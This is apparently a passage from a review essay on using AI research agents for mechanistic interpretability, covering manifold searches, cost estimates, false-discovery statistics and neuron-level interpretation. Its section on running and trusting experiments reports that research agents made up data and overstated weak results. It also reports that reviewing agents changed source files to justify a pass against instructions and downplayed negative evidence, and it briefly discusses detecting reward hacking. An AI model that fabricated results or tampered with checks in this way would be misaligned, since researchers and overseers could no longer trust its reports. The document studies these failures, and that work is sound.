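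These tools had helped agents in earlier tests, where researchers fine-tuned a model to hide a particular behaviour and asked an agent to find it. Such behaviour may be easier to read from activations than behaviour that arises in ordinary training. *Pando* (2026) reports that when models built for testing explained their decisions honestly, prompting them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, methods that use gradients to trace the output back through the model raised prediction accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing added little.

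Barez and colleagues conclude in their review that current internal tools give interpretability agents no clear gains, and that making them useful is an open challenge. This conclusion may not apply to interventions. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering because an agent that could change the model might have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also did not test a tool that reports positions on manifolds. With such a tool, an agent could find out how hot a described day is, for example, but would still have to work out whether the temperature affected the answer.

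### Running experiments and trusting them

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes how the company used an agent called Scribe in its own research. In an early test, researchers gave Scribe a genomics model, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting atoms, leaving it to choose what to look for. One of the atoms it picked responds to the DNA for ribosomal RNA, which cells use to make proteins. A paper had already reported the same atom. This was encouraging, though as with the published circuits, the language model might have already learned what to expect.

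Goodfire found that agents work much better in a computational notebook, which keeps code, results and comments in one file. The agent can fix an error without reloading the model, and a person can more easily check what it did. The agent's conclusions can still be wrong. Research has no equivalent of the test suite that software agents can run to see whether they have succeeded, and Goodfire found that agents tended to be too optimistic. Some made up data when a bug blocked an experiment. Others described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" or emphasised the one input in a hundred that worked. They also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, for example by accepting 100% accuracy at face value. Goodfire uses other agents as critics, during or after an experiment, and regards human checking as the main bottleneck.

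Chenhao Tan (2025) makes a similar argument in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*. Tan calls interpretability a "dream problem" for agents because they can run most experiments on a computer and test claims by intervening on the model. Agents can already run the experiments, so the difficulty is now in reviewing and trusting the results. Tan proposes automating part of the review as well.

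The resulting system is MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents had produced 20 of them and people the other 10. MechEvalAgent receives the plan, code, data and report, and divides the review among several agents:

- Coherence: Do the code and results match the plan and support the conclusions?
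- Reproducibility: Does the code run, and does an independent attempt give the same results? The agent that repeats the work cannot see the original report, so it can't copy the answers.
- Generalisability: Do the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task?

Each agent fills in a checklist of pass-or-fail questions. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one question about reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one about coherence. In one project, the research agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. In another, it reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave a higher correlation, 0.72, but the agent should still have reported that it used a subset.

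MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on over 80% of the questions. It found 67 of the 87 problems they identified, plus 51 others. When the researchers prevented it from running code, agreement fell to about 45%, so most of its value seems to come from repeating the work. The 51 extra problems may overstate its advantage over the human reviewers, because it recorded a failure if any of its three runs found one, while only one person reviewed each project. The human reviewers also co-wrote the study.

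The reviewing agents had some of the same faults as the research agents. In early tests they sometimes changed the source files to justify a pass, against their instructions, so the researchers had to restrict the agents' access. They also downplayed negative evidence when the instructions were unclear. People found 20 problems that MechEvalAgent missed, including a reported average that came from only one of the tasks. Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate a reviewing agent.

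Barez and colleagues propose several checks that do not rely on one agent's judgement of another. Experts would review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks had flagged. The pipeline would explain the same part of the model several times with different language models, and disagreement would trigger a review. Auditors would also test the pipeline on parts with known explanations and on parts designed to fool it. For manifolds, they could plant a synthetic circle and smooth noise in the activations to see whether the agent finds the circle and whether it mistakes the noise for a concept.

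### Agents and manifolds

None of these systems studied a shape:

| Study | What the agent decided | What it studied |
|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | How to test an explanation | Single atoms |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Which atoms matched a named concept, and how to test explanations | Single atoms and neurons |
| Tan and colleagues | Which atom matched a named concept | Single atoms |
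| Haklay and colleagues | How to test an explanation | Attention heads and MLPs |
| Khan and colleagues | How to test an explanation | Attention heads and MLPs |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Which behaviour to study, and how to test explanations | Responses to prompts |
| Goodfire | Which atoms to report, in the genomics test | Single atoms |
| Bai and colleagues | How to check finished research | Plans, code, data and reports |

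No agent appears to have found a manifold in a model, or worked out the coordinates of one, in a published study. Automated work on shapes has so far used fixed procedures, such as Tiblias and colleagues' shape fitting and Bhalla and colleagues' grouping of atoms. Neither includes designing new experiments to test the results.

Goodfire is developing specialised research agents to work out how models compute with the shapes once a pipeline has found them. The company has also turned an internal tool into a commercial product called Silico. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes it as a platform where agents carry out long machine learning projects, with access to Goodfire's methods for running, visualising and validating experiments.

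## What automation at scale would require

The argument that machines could find and explain manifolds at scale has six premises:

1. An unsupervised method can recover whole manifolds from a model's activations.
2. Research agents can name each candidate and test whether the model uses it.
3. The computing cost is bearable.
4. Errors stay manageable across tens of thousands of candidates.
5. The search covers the concepts that matter.
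6. Manifolds are the right unit for explaining a model.

The first two premises have partial support. Blocks recover most synthetic shapes, and agents can test explanations of single atoms, though none appears to have tested an explanation of a shape. The other four premises become pressing when the search covers a large model and nobody can look at every result.

### Computing cost

To search one layer, researchers have to save its activations, train a featurizer on them and test what the featurizer returns. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026, Goodfire reports running 3 billion tokens through Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter language model, and saving the activations from a single layer. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a useful autoencoder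 on a small model, but Goodfire says a model this large needs billions because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions.

At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive speed, the run would have taken almost a year. The company instead modified SGLang, open-source software for running large models efficiently. A machine with eight GPUs then processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines could finish the run in six hours. That is 480 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

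Much of the engineering went into keeping track of the tokens. SGLang gains speed by joining unrelated texts into one batch and cutting long texts into pieces. Goodfire's code copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory so that the model can keep running. Separate processes then move the copies to disk, sort the batch back into texts and record which token each activation came from. A manifold search needs these records because whoever interprets a shape has to look up the text that produced each point.

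Storing the activations from every layer of a 60-layer model would take about 2 petabytes for the same 3 billion tokens. Researchers could avoid this by training the featurizers on the activations as the model produces them and then discarding the activations.

Goodfire trained an autoencoder on the Kimi activations but did not report the cost. As a rough estimate, a block-sparse featurizer with 32,000 three-dimensional blocks, trained on activations of 4,096 numbers, would have about 790 million parameters in its encoder and decoder. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 3 billion tokens would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about ten hours. Repeating this for 60 layers, with 20 combinations of settings and random seeds, would take 12,000 GPU-hours, which is expensive for a university group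 but not for a company.

Testing the candidates takes more computation than saving the activations. Suppose a steering test moves each block to 20 positions on 200 prompts of 100 tokens and records the model's next-token probabilities. That is 400,000 tokens per block and 12.8 billion for all 32,000 blocks, more than four times as many as Goodfire saved. At the same speed, ten machines would need about 25 hours for each layer.

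The agents that interpret the results could cost far more. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Goodfire's Silico platform costs $1,000 a month, which pays for five to ten autonomous experiments a week. That is $23 to $46 per experiment. Running one experiment on each of 32,000 blocks would cost between $0.7 million and $1.5 million for a single layer, and would take one subscriber 61 years at ten a week. These figures are probably too high, since a Silico experiment can be a substantial project and checking one block should take much less work. The computing cost looks affordable as long as a cheap automatic test removes most candidates before an agent studies them.

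### False discoveries

An automatic test will sometimes accept a block that contains no manifold. With a 1% false positive rate, it would accept about 320 of the 32,000 blocks even if none contained a manifold. Each of these could come with a plausible plot and a label written by a language model.

In practice some blocks will contain manifolds, and how much a positive result means depends on how many. Let π be the share of blocks with a real manifold, s the probability that the test accepts a real one, and f the probability that it accepts a spurious one. The share of accepted blocks that are real is

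πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table uses s = 80% and f = 1% for both tests and assumes that their errors are independent.

| Blocks with a real manifold | Accepted by one test: real | Spurious | Share real | Accepted by both tests: real | Spurious | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,560 | 288 | 90% | 2,048 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 256 | 317 | 45% | 205 | 3 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 26 | 320 | 7% | 20 | 3 | 86% |

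The same test is therefore reliable if manifolds are common and nearly useless if they are rare. Nobody knows how common they are in a language model. Engels and colleagues found two clear manifolds among the roughly 2,000 Mistral clusters they inspected, or 0.1%, though they may have missed others.

A second test helps so much because each test a candidate passes multiplies the odds that it is real by s/f, which is 80 here. If 0.1% of candidates are real, the odds start at about 1 to 1,000, rise to 1 to 12 after one test and reach 6 to 1 after two. The second test also rejects a fifth of the real manifolds that passed the first. It can cost much more per candidate than the first, because few candidates reach it. In the middle row, an agent would need to examine only 573 blocks, which would cost $13,000 to $26,000 at Silico's prices.

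All of this depends on the tests being independent. If both mainly detect smoothness, half of the spurious blocks that pass the first test might also pass the second, which would leave about 160 spurious manifolds beside the 20 real ones in the bottom row. Retraining the featurizer with a new seed is not an independent test, because every run shares the same assumptions. Intervening on the model is closer to independent, because there is no particular reason to expect smooth noise in the activations to change the output in the predicted order.

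The simplest way to control such errors is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. Keeping the chance of even one false discovery below 5% across 32,000 blocks would require a false-positive rate of about 1.6 in a million for each test. Estimating that rate by shuffling data would take at least 640,000 shuffles per block.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a less demanding approach, which limits the expected share of false discoveries instead. It warns that most findings from a dictionary of 32,000 atoms may be false without such a correction, and it adapts a technique called Model-X knockoffs. For every atom, the technique generates a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other atoms but no link of its own to the outcome under study. Let W be the importance of the real atom for predicting the outcome minus the importance of its copy.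 For an irrelevant atom, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The researcher reports the atoms with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number of atoms with W ≤ −t) / (number of atoms with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries. If 200 atoms beat their copies by at least t and 19 copies beat their atoms by as much, the estimated share is 10%.

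Knockoffs need an outcome to predict, such as whether a text is positive or negative, and an unsupervised search has none. But running the complete search on artificial activations that contain no manifolds allows a similar calculation. If the search accepts 500 blocks on real activations and 300 on artificial ones, perhaps 300 of the 500 are spurious.

Correcting for the number of tests deals only with chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because it ran many tests without correction. Correction was enough to fix that error, but according to the paper, the difficulties in interpretability are more fundamental. Explanations can change radically with the random initialisation or with small changes to the input, and several different structures in a network can account for the same behaviour.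 A stricter threshold doesn't help researchers choose between two structures that both pass it. It also doesn't fix a baseline that lacks the smoothness of real activations, and with such a baseline, a larger sample would only make the false discoveries look more significant.

### Coverage

The manifolds found so far in language models mostly represent dates, ages, colours, temperatures and positions in a text. These concepts are common, vary smoothly and are easy to write prompts about. An unsupervised search doesn't need such prompts, but it is still more likely to find concepts that are common and vary smoothly.

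One requirement is enough examples of each concept. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would appear 3,000 times in Goodfire's 3 billion. If it has 20 distinguishable values, that leaves 150 activations for each, which may be enough to draw a curve. A concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would appear only 30 times, too few for any method to recover a detailed shape.

Training adds to the problem, since a featurizer reduces its average error mostly by improving on common concepts. That error can be very low even when the featurizer misses most concepts. Suppose a model has a million features whose frequencies fall off as in the model of Michaud and colleagues, with α = 0.5. The 10,000 most common features would account for 99.3% of all occurrences, so a featurizer that found only those would miss 99% of the features but only 0.7% of the occurrences.

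The tests are also biased towards simple shapes. A concept that branches or needs ten dimensions would probably fail Bhalla and colleagues' PCA check, even if it were common.

Unsupervised search is less likely to find many of the concepts that matter for safety. For example, reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task, happens when a model is working as an agent. Ordinary web text contains few examples, so a search of activations on web text might never encounter the relevant states. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of this behaviour, which it detects in real time using probes trained on labelled examples. An unsupervised search might also have found the signal, but Goodfire chose the labelled approach for a concept it already knew it cared about.

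Researchers can improve coverage by choosing which text to search. Goodfire's software can process transcripts that a model wrote earlier, so a search could use millions of tokens of agent transcripts instead of web pages. Someone would still have to guess which situations to include. That guess would be broader than "days of the week", but the least expected behaviour would be the hardest to include.

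It is also hard to measure how much a search has missed. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that the company judges unsupervised featurizers partly by whether they recover structures it already knows about, such as those that language models use for arithmetic. Another candidate is the evolutionary tree of life that Goodfire first found, using a supervised method, in Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. This is a sensible test, but researchers know about these structures because they thought to look for them, so a featurizer could recover every one and still miss unfamiliar ones.

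The method ecologists use to estimate animal populations would help estimate how many manifolds a model contains. If one search finds 100 manifolds, another finds 80, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. But the formula assumes that all manifolds are equally easy to find. If both searches find common concepts more easily, they will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate would also leave out anything that no search can detect. Chris Olah, a founder of the field who works at Anthropic, has raised the possibility that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*.

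### From shapes to computations

Even a complete and accurate list of manifolds would not explain how a model works, because a model could use the same manifold in different ways. It could rotate a circle of weekdays to find "two days later", measure an angle on it to count the days until Sunday, or use only a boundary between two groups of points to decide whether it is the weekend. Knowing the task isn't enough to identify the method either. Llama, for example, counts months forward indirectly, through ordinary addition.

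In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026), Goodfire compares manifolds to the data structures in a program and says that finding them is "only half the battle". The other half is finding the operations that the network performs on them, and Goodfire wants its specialised research agents to search for these operations at scale.

The search for operations is larger than the search for shapes. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000 manifolds each, there are a million possible links between them. If an operation combines two inputs, as addition does, there are about 500 million possible combinations of two inputs and an output. Most manifolds presumably don't interact, and tools such as attribution graphs could easily rule out many combinations. But each remaining one needs its own hypothesis and intervention, and a fixed script is least suited to that work.

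Goodfire has since released Silico, but it does not appear to have published a case in which agents started from discovered manifolds and worked out the computation that connects them. Balsam compared a model to an old, tangled program that researchers have become fairly good at reading but not at rewriting. His examples of more general progress include removing a language model's German while keeping its Dutch. Goodfire did this with parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations.

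In another of Balsam's examples, language models consistently said that someone who has had four drinks should drive home if everyone else at the party has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake, without searching for manifolds, to one neuron whose activity rose too slowly with the number of drinks. Increasing its activity corrected the answer without side effects. If single neurons are often this informative, researchers may not need to find manifolds first.

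### Neurons as a rival unit

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argued for interpreting individual neurons. He had helped develop the view that neurons are hard to interpret because networks pack unrelated concepts into them, but he now thinks that he and others misread the evidence.

The best-known example was a neuron in Inception-v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata noticed that both contain a V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. The essay, as quoted in a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes a similar case in a language model, where one neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses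 and translated the Bengali, and found that both also contained words with "pr".

Cammarata calls the usual pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by responding to one concept and then extends to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". The final phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last examples would think the neuron was responding to unrelated things.

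He supports this with two audits, which he carried out with the help of AI tools:

| Model | What the audit counted | One main meaning or job | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 of its 307,200 neurons | About 70% | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) | About 90% | About 7% have two related jobs; 2–4% are not yet understood |

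Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* compares the GPT-2 result with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata had interpreted in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. Mowshowitz rightly warns against reading this as a rise from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures come from different models and use different measures. In the 2023 project, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL and scored how well it accounted for the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 explanations scored 0.8 or more. A neuron can have one main meaning and still behave in ways that a short description doesn't predict.

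The result depends much more on what counts as a single meaning than on sampling error. With 500 neurons, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. A reader who allows enough branches can fit almost any set of examples under one heading. To test a heading, researchers would write it down first, then check whether it predicts which new texts activate the neuron and which similar texts do not. Cammarata describes the audit of Qwen as preliminary, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

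Nanda also doubts that understanding most of what each neuron does would give a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something dangerous only in combination with another neuron, such as one for socks, and GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons. The same objection applies to manifolds, since a list of shapes leaves out their combinations.

Cammarata expects the problem to become easier as the work proceeds. Each neuron connects to others, so a wrong explanation should conflict with the explanations around it, as a wrong word does in a crossword. He also says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. On this view, explaining an entire network may be easier than picking out a vague concept such as deception. If he is right, errors would become less of a problem at scale, whereas with independent tests they become more of one. He calls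 the strongest version of this claim highly speculative, and it would fail if the agents writing the explanations adjusted each one to fit its neighbours.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because they describe different places in the network. Cammarata's neurons are inside the MLPs, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so single neurons are natural units. Most manifold searches are run on the residual stream, where no axis is special. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the stream, so it responds to one side of a circle, and several neurons with different weights can cover the whole circle. Each neuron would have a clear meaning, such as "around Tuesday", but the cyclic order would appear only in the group. The curve detectors in Inception-v1 are like this.

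Analyzing neurons may also explain some of what the shapes leave out. When Llama adds numbers, the circles represent the quantities and 28 neurons do much of the adding, so an explanation has to include both the circles and the neurons. Balsam expects researchers to combine tools, using something like block-sparse featurizers for the residual stream and parameter decomposition for attention. He thinks MLPs are already sparse enough to interpret fairly easily.

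Researchers disagree about where to start. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixing to generalisation instead of superposition and wants to study a network's own parts without first untangling them. If that works, agents could begin from a fixed list of neurons, without having to train a featurizer, choose the number of active blocks or worry that another seed would give different units. They would still have to discover which neurons belong to the same circle, and labels alone may not be enough for that. A test could give an agent the labels of every neuron that reads a known shape, such as Llama's circle of months, and ask it to work out the shape. Nobody appears to have published such a test.
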